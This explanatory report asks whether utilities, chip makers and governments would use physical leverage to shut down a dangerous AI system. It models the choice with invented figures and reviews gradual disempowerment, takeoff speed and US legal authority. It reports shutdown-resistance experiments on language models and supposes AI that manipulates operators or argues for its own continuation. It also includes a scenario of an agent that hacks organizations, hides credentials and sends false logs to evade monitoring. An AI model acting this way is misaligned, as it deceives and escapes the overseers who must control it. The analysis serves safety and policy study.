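# Would institutions that depend on AI still use physical leverage against it?

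## What does it mean to have physical leverage over AI and not use it?

AI runs on chips, electricity, buildings, cooling, network links and the transport that brings in supplies, and people control all of these. Physical leverage is the power to stop or slow AI by withholding one of them. A leverage holder is any person or institution with that power, such as a utility, a chip maker, a data-center operator, a regulator or a government. Leverage holders might leave a dangerous system running that they could have stopped, because they have come to need AI, follow its advice, find its arguments convincing or earn their living from it.

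Dominion Energy is the electric utility for Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. *Top US data center-serving utility Dominion tops profit estimates* (Saha and Kearney, 2026) reported that its Virginia business had contracted nearly 53.8 gigawatts of data-center capacity by July 2026 (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). Suppose a government laboratory warned Dominion that an AI system in one of these data centers had begun breaking into other companies' computers, and asked the utility to disconnect the building. Dominion's engineers could open the breakers on the line that feeds it, but its managers might still decide not to.

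The utility's managers might doubt the danger, because there is no visible damage, the customer denies everything, and the evidence consists of computer logs that few people at a utility are trained to judge. They might also need the service. The same data center could run software for hospitals and banks, or for the utility itself. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes new AI tools that help utilities and grid operators cut costs and improve performance.

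Or they might fear for the company's income. In Dominion Energy Virginia's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025), 7 of its 54 data-center customers account for 72% of that year's demand to date, an average of about a tenth each. The Virginia business earned $670 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 22% in a year, while earnings in South Carolina fell. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the company plans to spend roughly $65 billion through 2030 to serve new data-center demand. Cutting off one building for a week would cost Dominion little compared with these sums, but losing the customer and being left with the power lines built for it would cost far more.

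### The levers and who holds them

Electricity is one lever among several, and they differ in how soon they take effect.

| Lever | Main holders | Effect on AI already running | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Chip designers, chip manufacturers, toolmakers, governments that license exports | None until installed chips wear out | Strong |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, regulators, owners of on-site generators | Stops it once backup power is gone too | Strong |
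| Data-center buildings and cooling | Owners, cloud companies, water suppliers, local governments that grant permits | Immediate, if operators shut down the servers | Strong |
| Network links | Telecom companies, cable owners, governments | Isolates it, though the computers keep working | Limited |
| Transport | Shipping and trucking firms, ports, customs agencies | Slow, through spare parts and generator fuel | Delays it |

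Very few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. If any of the three stopped supplying its customers, or if the governments that license their exports blocked sales, AI would grow more slowly everywhere. This would not stop a system that is already misbehaving, because chips installed in data centers keep working without their maker's help.

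Electricity offers leverage on both timescales. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts energy measures by stage. Before a data center is connected, a utility or regulator can demand safety assurances or ration capacity. During normal operation, it can monitor the load. In a crisis, it can reduce or cut the data center's electricity supply, which is called curtailment. The essay also includes rules against using private generators to get around grid controls.

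If a utility cuts power to a data center, the AI may keep running on backup generators. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centers switched without warning from the grid to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission lines, according to PJM (2026), which runs the grid for Virginia and a dozen other states. That was more than a third of the roughly 10 gigawatts of large computing load that PJM serves. To stop the AI, somebody would also have to shut off the generators, or wait for the fuel to run out and keep trucks from bringing more.

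The same event exposed a second difficulty, as PJM said the large, sudden drop in demand seriously threatened the grid's reliability and safety. A planned curtailment would be gentler because operators could turn down power plants in step with it, but cutting off many data centers at once would still take coordination. In November PJM proposed rules that would make computing loads of 50 megawatts or more stay connected through minor disturbances. The rules would make accidental switches to backup generators rarer, but data centers would still have the generators.

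It is also unclear who can use electricity as leverage over AI. PJM, a grid operator, wanted to curtail power to large customers that joined the grid without matching new power plants. On October 9, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity in the United States, rejected most of that plan. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commission found the curtailment plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. PJM was worried about a power shortage, not dangerous AI, but a company can still be physically able to cut power without having the legal right to do so.

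Data-center operators can act fastest, because their staff can shut down the servers directly. But a powerful system may be spread across more than one building. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is no red button for AI, because companies can turn off individual servers but very strong systems run across many computers. If those computers belong to several companies, all of them have to cooperate. AI companies are experimenting with layers of defense that detect suspicious behavior, stop the AI agents responsible, and shut down the computing resources those agents use. Researchers do not yet know whether this would work on a system designed to evade it.

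Cutting network links leaves the computers on but keeps the AI from reaching its users or anyone else's machines. This is practical for one building but drastic for an AI that has copied itself around the world. Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, examined three ways to counter such an AI: shutting down the entire internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude, and using specialized AI tools against it. The less responders know about which computers to isolate, the more they must disrupt service for everyone else.

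### Continuous takeoff and sudden takeover

Institutions' unwillingness to use physical leverage matters only if they have time to use it. In a sudden takeover, one AI system gains overwhelming power so fast that institutions cannot respond. Even a manager at Dominion who was eager to act would be too late. In a continuous takeoff, AI improves from roughly human-level to far greater ability over years and is widely used along the way. Chip makers, utilities, regulators and cloud companies would then have many chances to act, so if none of them did, lack of time could not fully explain why.

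This is why the question of unused leverage arises mainly in a continuous takeoff. Slow growth is safer in that it gives people more time to react, but it also gives them more time to become dependent on AI. A hospital that has let an AI system schedule its operating rooms for a month can quickly go back to its old method. After ten years it would struggle to, because the people who knew that method have retired.

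The two cases can also overlap. Years of gradual growth may include emergencies that last an hour, and a utility that needs a week of meetings to decide will respond to them too late. What matters is whether people can respond before the damage becomes irreversible.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic losses of control into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". Willingness matters only in the first group, where somebody can still stop the system and must decide whether to accept the consequences. A long delay could move a case from the first group to the second, for instance if the AI used the time to spread to computers that nobody can trace.

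### From having leverage to exercising it

An institution with physical leverage over AI must complete five steps before that leverage has any effect. Someone must notice a problem, someone must judge it serious, the institution must decide to act, a person with authority must give the order, and the people at the controls must carry it out.

At Dominion, different people would probably handle each step. The warning comes from outside, a security team assesses it, executives decide after talking to lawyers and the customer, a senior manager gives the order, and technicians open the breakers. The law determines who may order what, and how quickly. Any of these people could delay or refuse, and one failure is enough to leave the power on. Nobody has measured the real odds, but if each step had a 90% chance of success once the one before it had succeeded, the chance of completing all five would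 be about 59%. An institution could therefore be fairly dependable at every stage and still fail to act in about four cases out of ten.

Three things could make the steps fail:

- Reliance on AI: the institution may need AI to keep a service running, so that removing it is costly (operational reliance), or its staff may tend to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it (automation bias).
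- Persuasion by AI: the system's output may convince the people in charge to leave it on, whether through good reasons or through manipulation, which means changing what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses.
- Commercial capture: the leverage holder may serve the AI industry's interests because its own income, jobs or political support depend on that industry.

Operational reliance, automation bias and commercial capture can each act at more than one step. Operational reliance matters most at the decision, when managers consider what they would lose by going without the AI. Automation bias can act earlier, if the staff who should notice a problem are relying on an AI system's report that all is well. Commercial capture could lead executives to play down a warning, or to accept it but delay the order until after the next contract. A fallback, meaning a tested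 way to keep a service running without the AI it normally uses, makes the decision easier but does little if managers never believed there was a problem.

None of this requires misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A forecasting tool that does what its buyers want creates reliance by working well, and a utility's revenue from data centers does not depend on whether the AI running in them is misaligned. But misaligned AI could exploit all three weaknesses. It could make itself harder to replace, argue for its own continued use, or steer business toward the institutions able to shut it down.

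People could also lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Unused physical leverage could be part of the process. The circuit breakers would still work, but fewer and fewer of the people near them would have a reason to open one.

### "Un-unpluggability"

*Can’t we just unplug it?*, a 2023 essay, is an early list of reasons why unplugging AI might fail. An AI specialist wrote it after visiting Britain's foreign ministry, where officials asked whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. The essay gives six properties that make a system hard to shut down, and coins the word "un-unpluggability" for the result. Each property comes in degrees, and a system with enough of any one can be hard to shut down.

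Three of the six concern whether people can act. Rapidity means the system gains power too fast for anyone to react, as in a sudden takeover. Robustness means it has no single point of failure. Engineers aim for this, and they already plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines. Expansionism means the system copies itself or grows, as a computer virus or an invasive species does, until there is too much of it to remove.

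Dependence is the property that mainly affects whether people are willing to shut an AI system down. The author compares such a system to a bank that is "too big to fail" because its collapse would damage too many other things. That damage makes a shutdown less attractive, but the author thinks it may matter more that everything a shutdown would harm is valuable to somebody, who then has a reason to resist. It is therefore unclear who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" is. The author also draws a comparison with climate change, where the harm is relatively clear but the people who benefit from existing energy systems still make agreement hard. The danger from AI is more disputed, so agreement should be harder to reach.

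The remaining two properties fall partly on each side. Imperceptibility covers gains in power that nobody sees, which is a failure of detection. It also covers harmful goals that nobody recognizes, in which case people may know how powerful a system is and feel no need to turn it off. Defense includes weapons and hacking, which could physically prevent a shutdown. It also includes propaganda, legal protection and influence over key human operators, which work by changing what people want or believe they are allowed to do.

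The essay argues by analogy. Banks and telephone networks make it plausible that societies protect what they depend on, but they don't show how strong the effect would be for AI, or whether a clear enough danger would overcome it. The essay predicts that the first obstacles to unplugging AI would come from the collateral damage, and that the pressure to leave systems on would come perhaps as much from emotional attachment and misplaced concern for the AI's welfare as from economics. One commenter went further and expected that unplugging AI would become unthinkable even if everyone verbally agreed that the systems carried a 1% chance of human extinction.

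The author suggested two remedies for dependence. Institutions can avoid relying on increasingly capable systems that have not proved themselves, and they can plan how to relieve the harm that a shutdown would cause. An institution can make such a plan only if it knows which of its services would stop.

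## Why might people who could stop AI fail to do so?

Anyone deciding whether to cut off an AI system has to weigh two losses. If the system stays on, it may do harm. If it goes off, the leverage holder pays in lost service, lost income and angry customers, even if the danger later turns out to have been imaginary. Four quantities settle which loss is larger:

- p, the chance of serious harm as the holder perceives it
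- e, the chance that cutting the AI off would prevent that harm
- H, the size of the harm as it counts for the holder
- C, the cost of the cut to the holder

Leaving the system on has an expected loss of p × H. Cutting it off costs C, plus whatever harm gets through anyway, which is p × (1 − e) × H. A holder who wants the smaller expected loss will therefore cut the AI off when

p × e × H > C

Real managers do not calculate like this, and the condition leaves out legal limits, fear of blame and the option of waiting for better information. But most arguments about unused leverage depend on a claim about one of the four quantities, so it helps to consider each one separately.

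Suppose the managers of a utility in Dominion's position see a 10% chance that the AI in a customer's data center will do $10 billion of damage. Opening the breakers has an 80% chance of preventing it and would cost the company $200 million. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected damage prevented is 0.10 × 0.80 × $10 billion, or $800 million, which is four times the cost, so the managers should act. The same is true at any perceived risk above 2.5%.

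### A danger that never becomes obvious

People might keep thinking the chance of harm is low while it rises. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how this could happen. Machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual safety, so an AI system rewarded for reducing reported crime might suppress complaints and hide police failures. Investors who want their money to do good could end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking it has. For a while, people would notice such failures and fix the measures. Christiano expects that work to become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would then hand it to AI as well.

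In this scenario, people may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses a problem. Intellectual elites are unsure, because people are getting richer and AI's growing influence looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some governments slow AI down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

A few visible failures, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, might alert people to the danger. But Christiano notes that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without a clear warning they may not agree to expensive precautions.

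Suppose the utility's managers ask an AI security tool to review the evidence, and its reassuring report lowers their estimate of the danger from 10% to 5%. The left side falls to $400 million, which is still twice the cost, so they open the breakers.

Christiano was telling a story without data, and he wrote that any precise version of it was bound to be unlikely. Experiments can test his claim that advisers could mislead the people in charge, but his claim about missing warnings is harder to test because it predicts an absence of evidence.

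### The rising price of the off switch

Cutting off AI is likely to become more damaging as its use grows. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this happens through a series of steps that each look sensible at the time. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to competitors that do. Once AI sets the pace of business, managers need more AI to keep up, and they move from having it write emails to having it run departments and supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. The paper compares this to the power grid, which people could in principle switch off, but only with immense damage. Armed forces face the same problem, because a military that removed its AI would be outmatched by one that hadn't.

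An institution can find it too damaging to overrule its AI systems, let alone shut them down, well before it would collapse without them. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI had the better business strategy.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they came to want to. Ten are mainly technical, such as chips spreading to places that nobody tracks, or training methods becoming so efficient that small computers are enough. The other five are political, and the first is dependence. As AI enters the economy, the military and daily life, the visible harm from restraining it grows, even if the risks of continuing are larger. Investors fund data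 centers on the assumption that progress will continue. Voters may defend systems that do dangerous work for them or keep them company, and AI companies lobby against limits and may use their own systems to win over the public. Job losses and criminal misuse would push opinion toward restraint. Barnett rates dependence as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible, but considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to undo.

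Barnett proposes stopping the development of stronger AI, which would be much less disruptive than switching off the AI people already use. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size but let existing systems keep running, so a hospital would keep its scheduling software. This gives those who control chips an option that a utility able to cut the power doesn't have. But it works only while the existing systems are safe. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it afterward. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor much smaller computers or, as a last resort, disconnect the chips and give up the economic benefits.

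Suppose reliance triples the utility's cost to $600 million, because local hospitals and its own forecasting team now use the same data center. With the original 10% risk, the left side is still $800 million, so the managers still act. But they now act only if the risk is above 7.5%, up from 2.5%.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also warn that people can be technically able to stop a system and still be under strong pressure to keep it running. They add that institutions can lower the cost of stopping, C, by testing fallbacks and keeping staff who know how to do the work. Institutions therefore have some control over C. But a company has to pay for its fallback every year, which puts it at a disadvantage if its competitors don't.

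Some leverage holders do not depend on the AI they could stop. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, predicts that rival states will sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. A rival that destroyed another country's system would not lose the hospitals or tax revenue that depend on it. It would risk retaliation, though, and the paper's prediction concerns a single project that threatens to leave other countries behind. If all the major powers depended on similar AI, no government would have that reason to attack, and each would have its own economy to protect.

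### Institutions that stop needing people

People who could stop AI may also know about a danger but care less about the people it threatens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, pay for labor makes up around 60% of economic output, and consumer spending around 70%. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

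AI could weaken each of these ties. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens. If AI did the work of police and soldiers, fewer people could refuse an unjust order. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might be unable to follow them without its help.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to stop AI, even though they would presumably notice and object, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the market but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

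This would lead a regulator or ministry to give less weight to public harm when deciding whether to use physical leverage. Commercial capture has the same effect on a company. Suppose the utility's managers consider only the $4 billion of damage that would fall on their shareholders and large customers, and ignore the other $6 billion. With the original risk and cost, the left side is $320 million, which is still enough for them to act, but by a smaller margin.

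The most thorough reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but not that they will become poor or powerless as a group. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money decide what the economy produces. They would also keep their votes and public offices, and could have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies have strong reasons to keep control and are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI does what its users want and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power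 in a few people's hands or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

He also objects to treating every handover of decisions to AI as a loss. If AI is reliable and more competent than the officials it replaces, keeping decisions away from it could be a mistake, and a utility that leaves such a system running has not failed.

Davidson's argument gives good reason to think somebody would still have the authority to switch AI off, but weaker reason to think they would want to. If nearly all income comes from owning AI, switching it off threatens nearly all income, so the wealth that gives people power over AI also raises C. The concentration of power that Davidson considers more likely would leave the decision to a small group who could be fully in control and still have little reason to act, because they would own most of the AI and be best protected from the harm it does to others.

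Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power can outlive real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how they spend the money. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their powers through open conflict. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. If that is the better comparison, people would probably notice they were losing power and fight over it, so a gradual, unopposed loss is less plausible.

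Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the worry. In his scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and a public that comes to prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it. The elite consists of hundreds of people who distrust one another, and no country will let another inspect its AI closely enough to make a deal. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on the scale the theory requires.

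Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the theory on sociological grounds. He thinks gradual scenarios include too little about the social mechanisms that would advance or stop them. They contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows things down, so people only watch as society moves toward catastrophe. In the past, people have organized against technologies that threatened them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. People also often push back harder when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom. Because countries differ in their laws, welfare systems and politics, Jedlička expects them to take different paths rather than follow a single worldwide decline.

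This is a serious gap, and opposition could change every term in the condition except perhaps e. Protests make a danger harder to ignore, and they give politicians a reason to count harm to the public. A country that adopted AI slowly would also lose less by cutting it off. But the machine breakers are an awkward example because, as Jedlička says, their direct impact was often short-lived. They also had no physical leverage of the kind this report considers. Protest helps when it reaches someone who controls chips, power or permits. Jedlička also expects workers and firms whose living depends on AI to organize as "AI-loyalists", and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

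*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) argues that once AI can allocate resources at great speed, human deliberation seems too slow, and institutions rationally remove it. At a utility, that would mean cutting the people who judge warnings and approve a shutdown. This plausibly explains how an institution loses the ability to reach a decision, but not why the people losing their jobs, or anyone else, would let it happen.

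### Orders that nobody carries out

Even if a leader decides to act, the order may have no effect. Christiano imagines a country whose police, civil service and military run largely on AI. A military leader gives an order and the system doesn't carry it out. The government panics and tries to respond, but it has to use the same systems. This dependence lowers e, the chance that cutting works.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about nearly the opposite, a security force so obedient that it carries out orders human soldiers would have refused. Who is right depends on whether the AI obeys its operators. An obedient force is less of an obstacle to physical leverage, since a government that wants to cut the power can still do so. And if technicians can open a breaker by hand, the order doesn't have to pass through the AI.

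In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks people have been too quick to assume that AI would resist being shut down. A common argument is that an AI with almost any goal will want to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Thorstad replies that an AI can have several goals. If one of them is respecting human wishes, or if a catastrophe would ruin the others, it may prefer to shut down. The argument therefore depends on what the AI's goals are and how much each one counts, which he thinks its supporters have not established.

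He finds the experiments weak too. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. No run involved a serious danger, and most of the models did as they were told when the instructions were clear. However, the three resisting models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about much stronger systems.

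Thorstad also examines two mathematical arguments. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an AI that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to stop people from pressing its off button. Thorstad objects that this ignores what the AI would learn from an urgent request to stop, which is evidence that something terrible may happen if it continues. He compares the AI to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. Krakovna and Kramar's argument assumes that an AI is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training, however strangely those goals would make it act in new situations. Thorstad considers this implausible because current models carry lessons over from one case to another, so a model that refuses to steal a garden snake will probably also refuse to steal an albino one.

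If Thorstad is right, e is higher than many people fear. But he asks whether an AI would shut down when someone requests it, and the worry about unused leverage is that nobody will make the request. He partly addresses this worry by also requiring that the AI not try to prevent the request, which rules out manipulating its operators into keeping it on. The operators could still need the AI too much, or earn too much from it, to ask it to shut down. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) likewise argues that people could permanently lose power to systems they can switch off.

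### How the pressures combine

In the utility's case, any two of the three pressures are enough to keep the AI running, but one alone is not. The table uses the same invented numbers, in millions of dollars, and holds e at 80%.

| What has changed | p × e × H | C | Do the managers cut the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 200 | Yes |
| Reliance (C rises to 600) | 800 | 600 | Yes |
| AI advice (p falls to 5%) | 400 | 200 | Yes |
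| Capture (H shrinks to 4,000) | 320 | 200 | Yes |
| Reliance and AI advice | 400 | 600 | No |
| Reliance and capture | 320 | 600 | No |
| AI advice and capture | 160 | 200 | No |
| All three | 160 | 600 | No |

Different numbers would give a different pattern, and a large enough change in any one quantity could change the decision. But the example shows why someone who studies the pressures one at a time could find each of them modest and still underestimate their joint effect. Making the AI easier to shut down would not change the decision in the last case, because even if e rose to 100%, the left side would be only $200 million, a third of the cost.

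### A window that opens and closes

The quantities also change over time. As AI becomes more capable, people may see more danger in it, so the perceived risk p rises. They also come to rely on it, so the cost C rises too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p starts at 1% and grows by two percentage points a year, while C starts at $100 million and grows by half each year. The harm stays at $10 billion and e stays at 80%.

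| Year | p | p × e × H | C | Worth cutting off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80 | 100 | No |
| 1 | 3% | 240 | 150 | Yes |
| 2 | 5% | 400 | 225 | Yes |
| 3 | 7% | 560 | 338 | Yes |
| 4 | 9% | 720 | 506 | Yes |
| 5 | 11% | 880 | 759 | Yes |
| 6 | 13% | 1,040 | 1,139 | No |
| 7 | 15% | 1,200 | 1,709 | No |

From year 1 through year 5, the managers have good reason, by their own judgment, to shut the system down. The case for doing so is strongest in year 3. By year 6 they are more worried than ever and think the danger is about twice as likely as they did in year 3, but by the same judgment they now have good reason to leave the system on.

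But reliance can also raise H. Christiano warns of a point at which society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The more that hospitals, banks and power plants depend on AI, the more damage it can do by failing or turning against its users, and the stronger the case for cutting it off early. If H in the example grew by 20% a year, the window would stay open through year 14. If H grew as fast as C, the window would never close. So reliance protects AI from being shut down only when the holder gives more weight to losing the service than to the danger of depending on it. That is easy to do, because the loss would be certain and immediate, while the harm might come later or not at all.

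If e fell, cutting the power would stop being worthwhile sooner. If the AI could also run on computers the utility couldn't shut off, so that e was 40% instead of 80%, cutting the power would not be worthwhile in any year.

Davidson thinks people can wait, because a gradual problem gives them time to understand it and respond with the help of powerful AI. Barnett advises against waiting, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or which system will turn out to be dangerous, so governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it. The example gives some support to both. Cutting the power is worthwhile for five years, so a holder could spend the first two learning more and still act in time. But the AI could do its damage in the meantime, the cut costs more than twice as much in year 3 as in year 1, and the managers get no sign in year 5 that it is their last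 chance.

### What this means for the dispute over takeoff speed

People who expect a sudden takeover can accept most of this and still think it irrelevant. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang ask readers to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that is as good as a world-class AI researcher and works at 100 times human speed. If this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Hospitals and utilities could not become dependent on each new system in that time, so C might still be low. But p would stay low until the last moment, and e would then collapse because the AI had already escaped or gained the means to defend itself.

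On this view, the useful levers work before anyone builds the dangerous system, and they are chiefly control over chips and large training runs. A utility's power to disconnect a data center is at best a last resort. Christiano expects much the same problems in a fast takeoff, but inside one AI company, because there would be no time for AI to be widely used. Stopping the AI would then depend on the willingness of a few executives and engineers.

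If takeoff is continuous, people will have time to watch AI fail in small ways, pass laws, and practice shutting systems down. But reliance on AI will grow over the same years, so the outcome depends on whether institutions prepare faster than they lose their freedom to act. This makes early, fairly boring measures more valuable, such as keeping fallbacks working and deciding in advance how much danger would justify cutting off an AI system.

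The two views are compatible. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as what happens if nothing faster and more dramatic goes wrong first. Christiano's own story starts slowly but ends suddenly, with an unrecoverable failure that he expects to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few automated systems break down and cause others to fail. A utility would then have only hours to decide whether to cut power to a data center, and hospitals and emergency services might need the AI more than ever.

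## Who could order an AI system cut off, and how quickly?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, finds that United States law gives officials very little power to order an AI system disconnected. It concludes that if the government decided tomorrow that an AI had escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly.

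RAND defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A criminal using AI to rob a bank doesn't count, nor does an ordinary software failure, because in both cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

### Six rungs, from monitoring to the grid

The white paper lists the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

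| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its passwords and access keys | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on computers the developer doesn't control |
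| 4 | Shut down the data center | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, owners of shared data centers | Many companies must comply, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

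Private companies control every step up to and including the shutdown of a data center, and they can act without asking a judge. A court could compel an unwilling operator to act, but that takes time. The early steps already look unreliable. According to Colgan and colleagues, tests suggest that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring, and agents have obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

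The paper suggests that a power cut would be most useful in a middle range of emergencies, where a moderately capable AI system runs on computers people can find but its developer can't shut it down. If civilization were at stake, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. If the AI could set itself up on other computers faster than people could detect it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably fail.

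Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading AI model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent or the computers it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do. Throughout, it sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

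Each company in this scenario has a reason to do nothing, even if it is neither greedy nor careless. The developer has no way to shut the system off, the firm sees a product that works, and the data-center operator and the utility see a customer whose account is in order.

### Orders that keep the power on

Electricity law has no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility, or for a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). The authorities might eventually get a court order, but the AI could use the delay to copy itself. The division of powers between Washington and the states adds to the uncertainty, as it did when the federal regulator rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan (Howland).

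Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine a shutdown order, including the difficulty of finding the computers, backup generators on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The computers are hard to find because the buildings that could host a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could produce it.

This is political scientists' reading of the law, and no court has tested it. It covers only what officials can compel. A utility might still agree to a request, but without an order its managers would risk a lawsuit from the customer.

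The federal government can act fast when it wants electricity to keep flowing. PJM asked for emergency powers on July 13, 2026, ahead of hot weather, and the government granted them the next day for a week, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026). In October, when many power plants and transmission lines were due to be out of service for maintenance, PJM applied on the 11th and received an order the next day, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026).

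Both orders let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid alert, when an operator is cutting off customers or is about to. The announcements don't mention data centers, but *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (Kenney, 2026) reported that an earlier order that summer allowed data centers to run on their own backup power, reducing strain on the public grid. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation.

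So an official can get data centers off the grid in about a day, provided that their computers keep working. Such an order would not stop a dangerous AI. Data centers can also switch to their generators without an order, as many did on July 22, the day after PJM's summer order expired.

The legal basis for the orders is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary require temporary connections and the generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency. It was a modest power until recently. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) argues that the second Trump administration has used an authority meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration willing to read the law that broadly might also try to use it to cut off a data center. But the section covers orders to produce and deliver electricity,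 which is close to the opposite of withholding it, and the data center's owner could ask a judge to suspend the order.

Even a valid order only starts a clock. Disconnecting a building from the grid contains the AI only if

time to detect the problem + time to get an order + time until the generators stop < time the AI needs to set itself up elsewhere

Suppose detection takes 6 hours, an order to cut the power takes 24, and the data center's generators have fuel for 48. The AI then has 78 hours to move. If the data center's staff turned off the servers as soon as somebody detected the problem, the AI would have little more than 6. The operator's cooperation would therefore help much more than the utility's. A faster court would have a limited effect, since the generators account for 48 of the 78 hours.

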